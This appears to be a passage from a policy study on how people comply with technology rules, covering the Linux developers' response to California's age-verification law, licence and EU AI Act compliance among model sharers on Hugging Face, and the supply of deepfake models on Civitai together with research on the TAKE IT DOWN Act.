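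Even these refusals lack the crucial sign of defiance, which is an increase in the forbidden act. That increase would have to appear elsewhere, for instance in new distributions launched to avoid asking users' age. It's FOSS expected some projects to advertise "no age verification" as a feature. A rush of such launches, with users moving to them from Ubuntu, would be much better evidence of defiance than an angry post.

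All these responses were also statements made before anyone had to comply. Canonical's lawyers might have advised it to wait, and Hansson might have quietly added the interface after a letter from the state's Attorney General. Some developers may have been bargaining, since threatening to break a law or leave the state is an easy way to pressure the people who can still change it.

### From protest to exemption

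The legislature changed the law. On 11 February 2026, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who had written AB 1043, introduced AB 1856 to amend it. CyberInsider attributes the new bill to concerns raised by Linux developers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco non-profit that defends civil liberties online. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis of the April version, says the bill also dealt with streaming services' questions about family accounts. Wicks had a drafting error to fix too, because AB 1043 defined a "user" as a child but required systems to report which users were adults.

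By May the bill exempted open-source operating systems. EFF said that legislators had moved towards the exemption "after public outrage", but it still opposed the bill, which would also have extended the age signals to web browsers and websites. Legislators then dropped that extension (Alajaji, 2026, *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*). On 15 July EFF withdrew its opposition in a letter to the chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee (EFF, 2026, *A.B. 1856*).

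The Senate passed the bill with no votes against on 26 August, and the Assembly agreed to the final version 69–0 the next day. Governor Newsom approved it on 10 September 2026, according to the legislative record in GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 1856* (2026). The exemption became law less than four months before the duty would have applied.

Public complaint is typical of what Valerie Braithwaite calls resistance, and here it meant that most Linux developers didn't have to choose whether to obey the law. It's impossible to say how much each kind of pressure contributed, because legislators heard from an experienced lobbying organisation at about the same time as some developers were looking for ways to comply and others were promising not to.

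The request was also easy to grant. Linux Pro Magazine's *California May Exempt Linux from Its Age-Verification Law* links the exemption to the lack of a single company controlling Linux. Most children use phones, tablets and computers running Apple, Google or Microsoft systems, so legislators could exempt Linux and keep nearly all of the law's intended effect. The companies that had supported AB 1043 had no obvious reason to object.

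### What the exemption covers

The last amended text in LegiScan's *California AB1856* (2026), dated 21 August, excludes from "operating system provider" anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" under a licence that lets the recipient copy, redistribute and modify the software. Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu appear to qualify for this exclusion. MidnightBSD's ban on desktop use in California might not disqualify it, because the text doesn't mention a right to use the software.

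The exemption may be broader than legislators intended. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that the exemption covers the distributor, not just the openly licensed product. Microsoft gives away some applications under open licences, so its lawyers could argue that it no longer counts as an operating system provider, even for Windows. A court would probably reject a reading that made the law ineffective, but neither a court nor the Attorney General had ruled on the question when Novaknown published at the start of September.

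In other respects the exemption is narrow. The bill's definitions of "developer" and "covered application store" make no exception for open licences, so a volunteer who publishes a free photo editor, or a distribution that runs its own software store, may still have duties. The bill does exclude components that are not offered as stand-alone applications, and CyberInsider thinks this exclusion could cover the many small libraries that Linux systems download in the background.

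SteamOS, which the games company Valve builds for its handheld consoles, is a harder case because it is based on Arch Linux but includes Valve's proprietary store. According to TechSpot, it might still have to ask for users' ages. If so, it could show whether a Linux-based system can comply easily, but it would reveal little about volunteers, because Valve has staff, revenue and customer accounts.

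Alajaji (2026) reported in late November, in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*, that the main law was still due to take effect on 1 January. Most Linux projects will never have to obey its requirement for operating systems, so their compliance rate will remain unknown. Some may build the age signal anyway, because of similar laws elsewhere or because applications restrict people without one, as System76 said they would. In the second case, users' complaints about blocked applications could persuade developers to add the signal when a fine probably wouldn't have.

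### Comparing Linux developers with AI hobbyists

Some Linux volunteers are also hobbyist AI builders. Both groups publish work that anyone can copy and change, often without pay, and many of their members distrust official permission. They can't stop others from removing a safeguard, such as an age question or a model's refusal to answer.

A handful of Ubuntu developers can decide whether to comply for everyone who installs Ubuntu, and indirectly for distributions that build on it, such as elementary OS, while hobbyists who fine-tune models mostly decide for themselves, one upload at a time. The closest equivalent to Ubuntu's developers may be the people who maintain popular fine-tuning programs. If such a program labelled each new file with the original model's name, its users could comply with a labelling rule by default, as drone owners do with built-in Remote ID, and those who objected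 would have to delete the label themselves.

Linux projects are also easier to find and talk to than people who upload AI models under pseudonyms. The projects have names, websites and known leaders, and most hope to exist in ten years. Pseudonymous uploaders can abandon their accounts the same evening they upload a model, and they are less likely to respond to a consultation or seek legal advice. A regulator who heard only from organised projects would therefore get too favourable an impression of how hobbyists will behave.

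California's law required developers to add something, so a project could break it by doing nothing, whereas a hobbyist who does nothing complies with a ban on publishing certain models. The Linux case is therefore more informative about duties to register or label a model than about bans. It suggests that many people with such duties will wait for somebody else to build an easy way to comply, and that a smaller number will refuse however easy it is.

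AI hobbyists can lobby too, and they have richer allies than the Linux volunteers did. Nvidia, for example, issued an open letter defending open weights. But Nvidia sells chips, so it might be satisfied with a law that protected companies releasing open-weight models and still required individuals to do the paperwork.

Legislators may also find an exemption for AI hobbyists harder to accept than one for Linux. Exempting Linux means a few children's computers won't report an age bracket. If a law is meant to keep dangerous models from spreading, exempting models that anyone may copy and modify would leave out the ones that are hardest to withdraw. The EU AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

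## Model sharers, licence terms and the EU AI Act

People who share AI models already have legal duties, and most neglect them without comment. Linux developers, by contrast, argued in public about a duty that most of them will never have to perform. Some of the model sharers' duties come from copyright licences, which set the terms for reusing somebody else's model, and others come from the EU AI Act. Hardly anyone checks whether hobbyists fulfil these duties, so their behaviour shows what people do when neglecting a rule is easy and seems harmless.

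### What a model licence requires

A licence gives people permission to copy and change a work on certain conditions. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow people to do almost anything with the work, including sell it, as long as they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. Restrictive licences include copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same or a compatible licence, and non-commercial licences, which forbid making money from the work.

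Since about 2022, some developers have also used licences that restrict how people may use an AI model, for instance by forbidding harassment or malware. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) found such clauses in the licences of 12.1% of the licensed models on Hugging Face, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a Gemma model to write ghost stories. The Gemma terms, quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), require her to give a copy of Google's agreement to everyone who receives her version. The agreement also prohibits certain uses, such as sexual chatbots. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that these restrictions generally carry over to derivative models. If she labels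 her upload "Apache 2.0", she tells the people who download it that they may do things Google has forbidden. She can comply in a few minutes by copying a file and choosing the right label.

### Restrictions that disappear

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li et al., 2025), a study led from Queen's University in Canada, audited how often people keep such terms. The team collected the licence labels of 1.6 million models, picked the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes", and searched GitHub for software that loads them. They found nearly 140,000 projects and compared each project's licence with that of the model it used. Of 362,424 transitions from a model to an application, 128,568 (35.5%) dropped restrictive terms. In 85% of these cases, the model had an AI-specific licence and the application had a permissive one.

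The 35.5% figure depends on how one reads the licences. Jewitt and colleagues got 1.1% and 3.2% using two other licence compatibility tables. They consider those tables inadequate because neither properly covers AI-specific licences. Their own figure would fall to about 5% without the transitions from AI-specific to permissive licences.

Many of these applications probably contain only a line of code that downloads the model, not a copy of it. Developers who put their own code under the MIT licence may not think they are relicensing anybody's model, and a court might agree. So the 35.5% is better evidence of how often an application's licence omits the model's restrictions than of how often developers break the law.

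Laufer and colleagues studied something closer to what hobbyists do, because they traced fine-tuned and otherwise modified models rather than applications. They examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found 320,065 cases in which they could compare a model's licence with that of the model it came from. The licence had changed in 15% of those cases, mostly from more restrictive to more permissive. When Gemma's licence changed, it was most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT.

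That means 85% of derivative models kept the original licence, which looks much better than the record of the applications. But more than 60% of the licences on Hugging Face are permissive, and people have little reason to change those. Among derivatives of models with restrictive licences, the share that changed the licence is probably well above 15%.

### Missing licence texts

Even permissive licences have the condition that people pass on the text and the copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether models, datasets and applications with permissive labels actually included both:

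| Who published what | Items | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datasets on Hugging Face | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models on Hugging Face | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Models and datasets from 15 major organisations | 462 | 1.7% | 6.3% | 1.5% |
| Applications on GitHub | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The third row matters most for judging hobbyists because it shows that the neglect isn't peculiar to amateurs. It covers the 15 verified organisations with the most followers on Hugging Face among those with items in the audit. Only seven of their 462 items (1.5%) had both the text and the notice. Three of the seven came from Intel, three from the research institute Ai2 and one from Microsoft. None of Google's 116 items or Meta's 133 had both. The other publishers did better, with both in about 3% of their items.

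Google doesn't break its own licence by leaving out the text, since the conditions bind people who reuse the model, not its owner. But the omission makes it harder for everyone else to comply, because a hobbyist can't pass on a copyright notice she never received.

### The AI Act on Hugging Face

The AI Act is public law backed by fines, so people might take it more seriously than a licence. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for signs of this on Hugging Face. They searched the public material posted there up to 2 September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The material included more than 4.2 million repository cards (pages that describe a model, dataset or demonstration app), one million discussions and 73 million commits (records of changes to files).

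Two people classified every match by hand. They discarded more than half of the matches, many of them because "AIA", one of the search terms, is also the code for a language called Arosi. That left 1,567 records. The number of cards offering tools here follows from the other figures:

| What the record does | Cards | Discussions | Commits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims compliance or says who is responsible for it | 1,128 | 16 | 63 |
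| Explains the Act or uses its text as material | 137 | 7 | 34 |
| Offers a tool to help people comply | 117 | 3 | 35 |
| Says the Act doesn't apply | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Alleges a violation | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 1,394 | 41 | 132 |

Roughly one in 2,000 model cards mentions the Act (1,012 of about two million). Most of these give it only a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners say their model complies, and others tell European users that compliance is the users' responsibility. Few explain what they did to comply, so a reader usually can't check the claim.

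Users hardly police one another either. One person started ten of the 15 discussions that allege a violation. Other users reported that person as a spammer in three of them, and the repository owners hid two. Four of the other five complaints were about licences or copyright. Informal sanctions like those among Debian's volunteers seem almost absent from Hugging Face, at least for the AI Act.

In one discussion, the owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 say they have officially retired both models, partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements. A hobbyist who has never read the Act could still lose an official source of a model because of it.

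### Why silence is not a violation

Most of the other 1,999 in every 2,000 model sharers have no duty as providers of general-purpose models, because they used far too little computing power, so it would be wrong to conclude that they are all breaking the law. Even using the upper end of Epoch AI's count of models above the Commission's threshold, three times as many model cards mention the Act, so many of the people who mention it probably didn't need to.

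A provider can also comply without naming the Act, for example by publishing a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues left out cards in languages other than English. They also couldn't see private repositories or gated ones, where users must accept terms before downloading. Some owners may have gated a model to comply with the Act.

To measure compliance, researchers would have to list the models whose providers have duties under the Act and look for the required documents. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend deeper checks of this sort but did not attempt them. Their study is good evidence that model sharers rarely mention the Act in everyday discussion, but very weak evidence about how many of them violate it.

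### Marks on generated content

The Act's marking duty could reach more hobbyists, because it has no computing threshold. Since August 2026, providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text have had to mark the output so that software can detect its origin. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) reports that the exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover this duty. But the duty applies only to complete systems, not to the models inside them. A hobbyist who uploads only an image model's weights therefore doesn't have to mark anything, while one who also puts up a web page where visitors can generate pictures may have to.

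Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of them and adequate visible labels for deepfakes in only 8%. The Act requires both. The study dates from before the duty applied, so these figures are a baseline from when marking was voluntary, not compliance rates. The grace period for older systems ended too recently for a fair second measurement.

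Marking takes more work than copying a licence. Official guidelines let a provider use a single technique if it is good enough, but the Code of Practice requires both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). *AI Watermarking* (2026) identifies only three companies that had deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025: Google, Meta and Amazon. Rijsbosch and colleagues also list Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which publish open models and use a free watermarking library in some of them. A hobbyist who builds on their code may get the watermark automatically, but she could also remove it because she controls the program that adds it.

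### Explaining the neglect

Some people plainly don't understand the rules. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted online discussions about licences by topic. On the pages of language models, 21% of the discussions asked what a licence allowed, compared with 4% on the pages of ordinary software projects. Individuals also left out licences more often than companies did. For every 100 models under Apache 2.0, individuals had published about 111 with no licence at all and companies about 67. (The "individuals" include everyone whom Hugging Face did not tag as a company, so some may be universities.)

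Telling developers about licence conflicts doesn't seem to be enough to get most of them fixed, which suggests that ignorance isn't the main cause. Wang and colleagues reported apparent conflicts to 60 active, widely used projects. Developers confirmed 11 of the conflicts and had fixed eight (13% of those reported) by the time of writing. They rejected nine and had not responded to the other 40 reports, though some may just have been slow to reply. Ignorance is also a poor explanation for Google and Meta, which employ many lawyers.

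Unclear scope matters more for some duties than for others. Specialists' estimates of the share of conflicting applications range from 1.1% to 35.5%, so a hobbyist can hardly be confident about what an AI-specific licence requires. Marking duties are similarly unclear, and *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) argues that providers have no clear way to comply without agreed technical standards.

The AI Act's scope is confusing too. One model owner in the Hugging Face study wrote that their model is not general-purpose because training took less than 10²³ operations, and treated that figure as part of the Act. It comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. The owner may well be right that no provider duties apply, but the threshold could change without a new law. Unclear scope can't explain the missing licence texts, though, because the MIT licence states the condition in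 one sentence.

Expense and effort can't explain the missing licence texts either, since copying one is free and takes about a minute. Most licence conflicts would also be easy to fix. In the 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues calculated that 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications would disappear if the developer chose a different licence, though some developers wouldn't want the alternative. Expense and effort are more plausible obstacles to marking AI output, especially for a hobbyist who would have to set up signed metadata and a watermark for an app she gives away.

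All of this is consistent with weak enforcement. Tools for tracking whether people respect restrictions on use are "severely lacking", according to McDuff and colleagues, and a company can't sue over a violation it doesn't know about. Courts do enforce software licences. In 2024 a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for violating a copyleft licence. But a hobbyist with no revenue is seldom worth suing. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the appeal of openness outweighs the fear of legal action, though they can't determine anyone's motives from data on licence labels.

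The design of the two sites probably explains the difference between Hugging Face and GitHub, where 74% of the applications had a full licence text and a copyright notice. A file called LICENSE is a standard part of a GitHub project. On Hugging Face, people choose a licence as a label on the card, and the site doesn't make them add the text. Fear of a lawsuit probably doesn't explain the GitHub figure, because hobbyists who publish free software there are rarely sued for leaving out the text or notice.

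GitHub developers' handling of other people's notices supports this explanation. When a model came with a full licence text and copyright notice, Jewitt and colleagues found its notice in only 5.75% of the applications that used it (121 of 2,104 links). Most applications on GitHub carry their own licence, which custom and the site's design help developers to add, but neither helps them pass on a model's notice.

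Evidence on copyleft licences supports the same conclusion. In a follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) found that copyleft terms survived 39% of the steps from model to application, while AI-specific terms survived only 4.2%. Software developers have had decades to get used to copyleft and to build tools that check for it. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has an AI-specific licence. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped the model's licence terms.

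The best explanation is therefore that weak enforcement lets people neglect almost any of these duties, while habit and site design largely determine which ones they neglect. Little of this looks like defiance, since hardly anyone announces a refusal to comply and nobody has shown that resenting licences makes people strip them more often.

### Prompts, defaults and checks

If the design of the site matters this much, a repository could raise compliance without punishing anyone. Demonstration apps on Hugging Face won't run without a card, and 99.5% of them have one, compared with 66% of models, for which a card is optional.

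Software can also write the documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30% of derivative models had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated", apparently because popular fine-tuning programs produce the text. If those programs also recorded the original model's licence, the upload form could select that licence by default and prompt anyone who changed it to confirm that the original terms allowed the change.

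Researchers have proposed similar checks. Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to display the licences of the models and datasets a project builds on, and to warn people when the terms conflict. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest an automatic test, modelled on GitHub's security alerts, to check whether a repository's developers need to report on its compliance with the AI Act. An accurate test would show most hobbyists that they have nothing to report, which would be useful.

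These checks would need better records. Of 1.9 million models in the 2026 audit of licence texts, only 29.6% had a recorded source model (some weren't built from an earlier one) and 7.1% had recorded training data. A warning system can't detect a conflict with a licence that is missing from the records. Fine-tuning programs could supply much of the missing information, because they have to load the original model and so have its name.

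A check can also produce paperwork without changing behaviour. Hugging Face's rule ensures that an app has a card, but the card doesn't have to contain anything useful. If the site asked everyone to confirm at upload that they complied with the AI Act, it would soon have millions of confirmations, most as hard to verify as the 1,128 claims already there. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) raises a similar worry about marking, which could become a formality because the Act doesn't require anyone independent of the provider to audit the marks.

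Defaults should therefore work best when the software can perform the duty itself, by copying a licence or adding a watermark, and less well when the hobbyist has to find something out, such as whether her training data included copyrighted books. Similarly, most cryptocurrency owners neglected the part of their tax return that was not pre-filled.

Someone who objects to a restriction can change the default or upload the model elsewhere. Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need compliance to add contractual terms or gate their models. Gating can't control what people do with a file once they have it, but it does ensure that they have seen the terms, much as the tick box on grant applications seems to have done for biologists on JOGL.

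Hugging Face could adopt any of these measures by changing its own software, affecting more than three million models. The site's owner therefore has a great deal of influence. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues. Nvidia has campaigned for open weights, so a form that makes lawful sharing easier would suit it better than one that discourages uploads.

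Nobody has tested how much such prompts would change behaviour. The site could test this cheaply by showing a licence warning for a month to a random half of the people who upload derivative models, then comparing how many in each half kept the original terms.

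## Bans on deepfake models and images

Making a fake nude picture of a classmate is a deliberate act, whereas most hobbyists who leave out a model's licence text probably never think about it. Bans on such images, and on the models that generate them, also have far more public support than most rules on AI models. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) cites surveys from various countries in which people overwhelmingly condemned making and sharing the images, though some were more tolerant of viewing them. Hobbyists can comply by doing nothing, so ignorance and inconvenience, which explain much of the non-compliance among drone pilots and cryptocurrency owners, explain much less here. The main question is whether anything deters a determined minority.

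A deepfake is a realistic fake picture, video or recording of a real person. Hobbyists can fine-tune an image model to imitate a specific person and share the result, usually as a small file called an adapter that works only with the original model. Researchers count these adapters as deepfake models.

### A few thousand suppliers

Civitai, an image-model repository, was the main public source of deepfake models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024 the site offered 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in about two years. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) used a different label and found nearly the same number, 33,804 adapters, about 15% of the site's total. Of some 2,000 deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues checked by hand, 96%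 imitated women. "Celebrity" was a loose term, since at least one of the people had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Some people who uploaded these models weren't breaking Civitai's rules. At the time, the site banned sexual pictures of real people but allowed models of real people as long as the example pictures on the model's page were innocent. Hawkins and colleagues call this a loophole, because many models had tags or descriptions that hinted at sexual use.

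The 34,439 models came from only 2,804 accounts. The middle row here follows from the other figures that Hawkins and colleagues give:

| Accounts | Number | Models uploaded | Share of models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most active account | 1 | 975 | 2.8% |
| Others with at least two models | 1,406 | 32,067 | 93.1% |
| Accounts with one model | 1,397 | 1,397 | 4.1% |

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning prolific users could reduce the supply of deepfake models. If a site or a court had stopped the 1,407 accounts with more than one model, 96% of the supply would have disappeared. That is a much smaller group to police than the one the Norwegian tax agency faced, which was more than 270,000 people who hadn't declared their cryptocurrency. Someone who has uploaded hundreds of models also leaves plenty of evidence, and prosecuting even one such person could be worth the cost.

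However, removing only the most active account would have left 97% of the models in place. A banned user can open another account, and other people may upload similar models. Wagner and Cetinic identified 8,243 individuals whom the models imitated, so many of these individuals were probably the subject of several models, some by different uploaders. Downloaded copies are an even bigger problem, because stopping a prolific uploader early prevents hundreds of models, but a ban two years later doesn't remove the files other people already have. People who tried it once are probably the easiest to deter, but they supplied only 4% of the models.

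Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive for most uploaders. Civitai users could tip them in the site's own currency, but the tips for all these models totaled roughly $1,500, or about 50 cents per account. Some users also posted rewards for models they wanted. In a study described in Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn*, 86% of the requests for deepfakes on Civitai involved adapters. Wagner and Cetinic point out that the site also ranked uploaders on a "celebrity-creator leaderboard". Public condemnation has little effect where users post under pseudonyms and the people whose opinion they care about reward them.

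### Civitai removes the models

Payment companies ended the open sharing of models and images of real people on Civitai. The site was due to lose its card processor on 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. On 22 May it announced that it would remove all such models and images, however innocent. *Policy Update* (2025), the announcement, describes the removal as a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment firms. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

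Some users moved their models to a similar site, Tensor.Art. In July it also restricted models of celebrities because of pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Both sites depended on payment firms, much as the sellers of denial-of-service attacks depended on PayPal. Payment firms don't have this leverage over a hobbyist who gives models away from a free account elsewhere.

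Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, but users had begun organising an archive in May, when the site first signalled a change of policy. They sped up after the site announced the ban later that month and gave uploaders a short time before their files disappeared. By July, more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. One would expect a similar rush to download before any ban on files. Advance notice is fairer to people who have done nothing wrong, but it also gives everyone else time to make copies.

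The 5,000 models are about a tenth of those Civitai deleted. The true proportion that survived must be higher, because the reporter could find only models the archivists had listed, and nobody can count private copies. Still, visitors could no longer browse tens of thousands of these models on a popular site, which probably deterred some who were merely curious, though no study has measured how many.

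### What Hugging Face did

Hugging Face didn't respond to 404 Media's questions. Its policy already forbade sexual content without the explicit consent of the people it showed, so it could have acted without writing a new rule. In 2022, its staff had already blocked, within days of a public controversy, a chatbot model trained on hateful forum posts (Gorwa and Veale, 2024, *Moderating model marketplaces*).

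In this case, Hugging Face acted mostly when journalists sent it links. A few accounts appeared to have uploaded much of the archive of AI models for making sexual images of celebrities, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. After Transformer sent Hugging Face a list, the company removed some of the models but did not ban the uploaders. The small number of uploaders should have made enforcement easy, but it made little difference because the company targeted individual files.

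A year later, most of those accounts still existed, though some or all of their content was gone. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that the site still hosted many such models, including more than a dozen from one user that targeted people in and around politics. Anyone watching these accounts could learn that users who upload a forbidden model might lose the file but will probably keep their account.

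Hugging Face also hosts demonstration apps, which let visitors use a model without installing anything. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the non-profit AI Forensics reports setting up some apps of its own to see what people asked for. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. These figures cover visitors to a few image apps, not Hugging Face users in general. AI Forensics also reviewed nearly 500 existing apps. According to a senator's letter to Hugging Face, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, only 3% showed any sign of checking the images they produced, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

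A host can enforce its rules better if it chooses to. Even before the 2025 ban, Civitai prohibited photorealistic models of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found none there. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models intended for child abuse images, before anyone could download the files. Those attempts suggest that some people will try to break even a rule that almost everyone supports.

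### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and three forums

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened to deepfake images after the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act makes it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate images of people, real or AI-generated, without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images on request. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, and President Trump had already indicated that he would sign it. On 5 May MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for fake pornography, closed permanently, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off. Because the two events were a week apart, the study treated them as a single shock.

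They then counted weekly posts on three other forums until the end of September 2025. One was the anonymous message board 4chan. They called the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there. On these two sites, they also counted newly active contributors, meaning people who had not posted in the previous two months.

Comparing posts before and after the law would be misleading, because a forum may be growing anyway. The researchers therefore used the synthetic control method, which predicts what would have happened without the law from similar sections that the law shouldn't have affected. Suppose a forum's deepfake section gets 100 posts a week, and the average of two ordinary pornography sections has followed it closely for months. After the law, that average rises to 110 while the deepfake section rises to 150. The prediction is 110, so the estimated effect of the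 law is 40 extra posts a week. In the actual study, the researchers used the best-matching weighted average, drawn from up to several dozen sections.

To check whether a difference might be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if the law had affected it. A rank of 1 means that a section departed from its prediction more sharply than any other.

| Forum section | What they counted | Average weekly difference from prediction | Rank |
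| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |

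The increase on Website A equaled about half of the deepfake section's average weekly posts during the study. On 4chan it was about a third, and in Website B's AI-generated section a little over a tenth. The last two rows of the table are compatible with no change.

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request section, 86% asked for fake sexual images of someone. Requesters often described the victims as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates, and most victims seemed to be private individuals. Many requesters evidently relied on others to make the images, so more people want deepfakes than make them.

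### Did the law fail to deter?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that for many users of these sites "awareness exists, but deterrence does not". Posting didn't drop suddenly, as file sharing did in Sweden in 2009, which is evidence against the idea that passing a popular law would by itself reduce posting. But the study's evidence for both the awareness and the lack of deterrence is weaker than their wording suggests.

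Nobody asked the users whether they had heard of the Act. The main evidence of awareness is that posting on Website A began to rise in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote, which suggests users may have anticipated the law. But a British deadline for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content also fell on 16 March. When the researchers moved the starting date back to that day, the average increase was much the same, at 763 posts a week. They accept that they can't separate the effects of the two laws. Something unrelated could also have caused the rise, and users who had never heard of either law could have moved to Website A after MrDeepfakes closed because it was still open.

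Better image generators could also have produced some of the increase. They would raise the number of AI images but have little effect on the ordinary pornography sections used for the prediction, so the method would wrongly count the difference as an effect of the law. On Website B, the increase appeared only in the AI-generated section, which can include pictures of people who don't exist. The section for fakes, whose definition is closer to what the Act prohibits, showed no significant change. The researchers acknowledge that users may also have changed how they labelled their posts.

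The evidence from 4chan is weaker than the large number makes it seem. The site was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the House vote, so people may have been catching up on requests. The comparison also covered only ten sections, so the request section had a one in ten chance of ranking first by luck alone.

The study covers only forums that stayed open, so total activity could have fallen even as theirs rose. A fall in total posts seems unlikely, because MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that. The comparison is rough, since a post could hold one picture or many and MrDeepfakes may have been busier in its last year. Total viewing could still have fallen, and private groups could have grown or shrunk unnoticed.

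The conclusion about deterrence has a more basic problem because the study covers a period when users had little enforcement to fear. The Act gave platforms a year to set up a removal procedure, so that duty began in May 2026, eight months after the data end. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the three forums were taking images down. If the certainty of being caught is what deters people, a law that has yet to produce a visible case is unlikely to deter many of them. The study therefore can't show how users would respond to prosecutions, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call for research on more active enforcement.

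It also counts images rather than models, so fewer people could have been building deepfake models while others made more pictures with the existing ones. Civitai's ban took effect less than four weeks into the period after the vote, and posting should have fallen if images had depended on new models from Civitai. It didn't fall on these forums, probably because so many people already had copies of the older models.

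The results do not establish defiance either. Some of the extra posts probably came from people displaced from MrDeepfakes, and there is no evidence that anyone posted more because the law had annoyed them. This community has been displaced before. MrDeepfakes opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

### Laws against images and laws against tools

The TAKE IT DOWN Act prohibits publishing the images, so a hobbyist doesn't break it merely by sharing a model. As of June 2026, neither the United States nor Britain had an explicit ban in force on distributing tools for making non-consensual sexual images, according to Transformer, though Britain had passed one that was awaiting implementation. In 2025 the British government also proposed making it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate child abuse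 images. A possession offence would cover people who never upload anything, but the police would first need a reason to search their computers.

Courts have already imposed heavy penalties for making and posting images. In October 2024 an English court sentenced a man to 18 years in prison for offences that included making child abuse images with AI software. In September 2025 an Australian court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of women on MrDeepfakes. Neither case was about sharing a model. People who upload models and tell themselves that only the users do harm would learn more from a prosecution for sharing a model alone.

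The European Union has gone further by banning the tools. Its ban on "nudification" apps, which generate sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers child abuse images. Nobody may place an AI system on the EU market to generate such images, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it from doing so (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). The ban also applies to deployers, the Act's term for anyone who uses a system outside a purely personal activity. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026).

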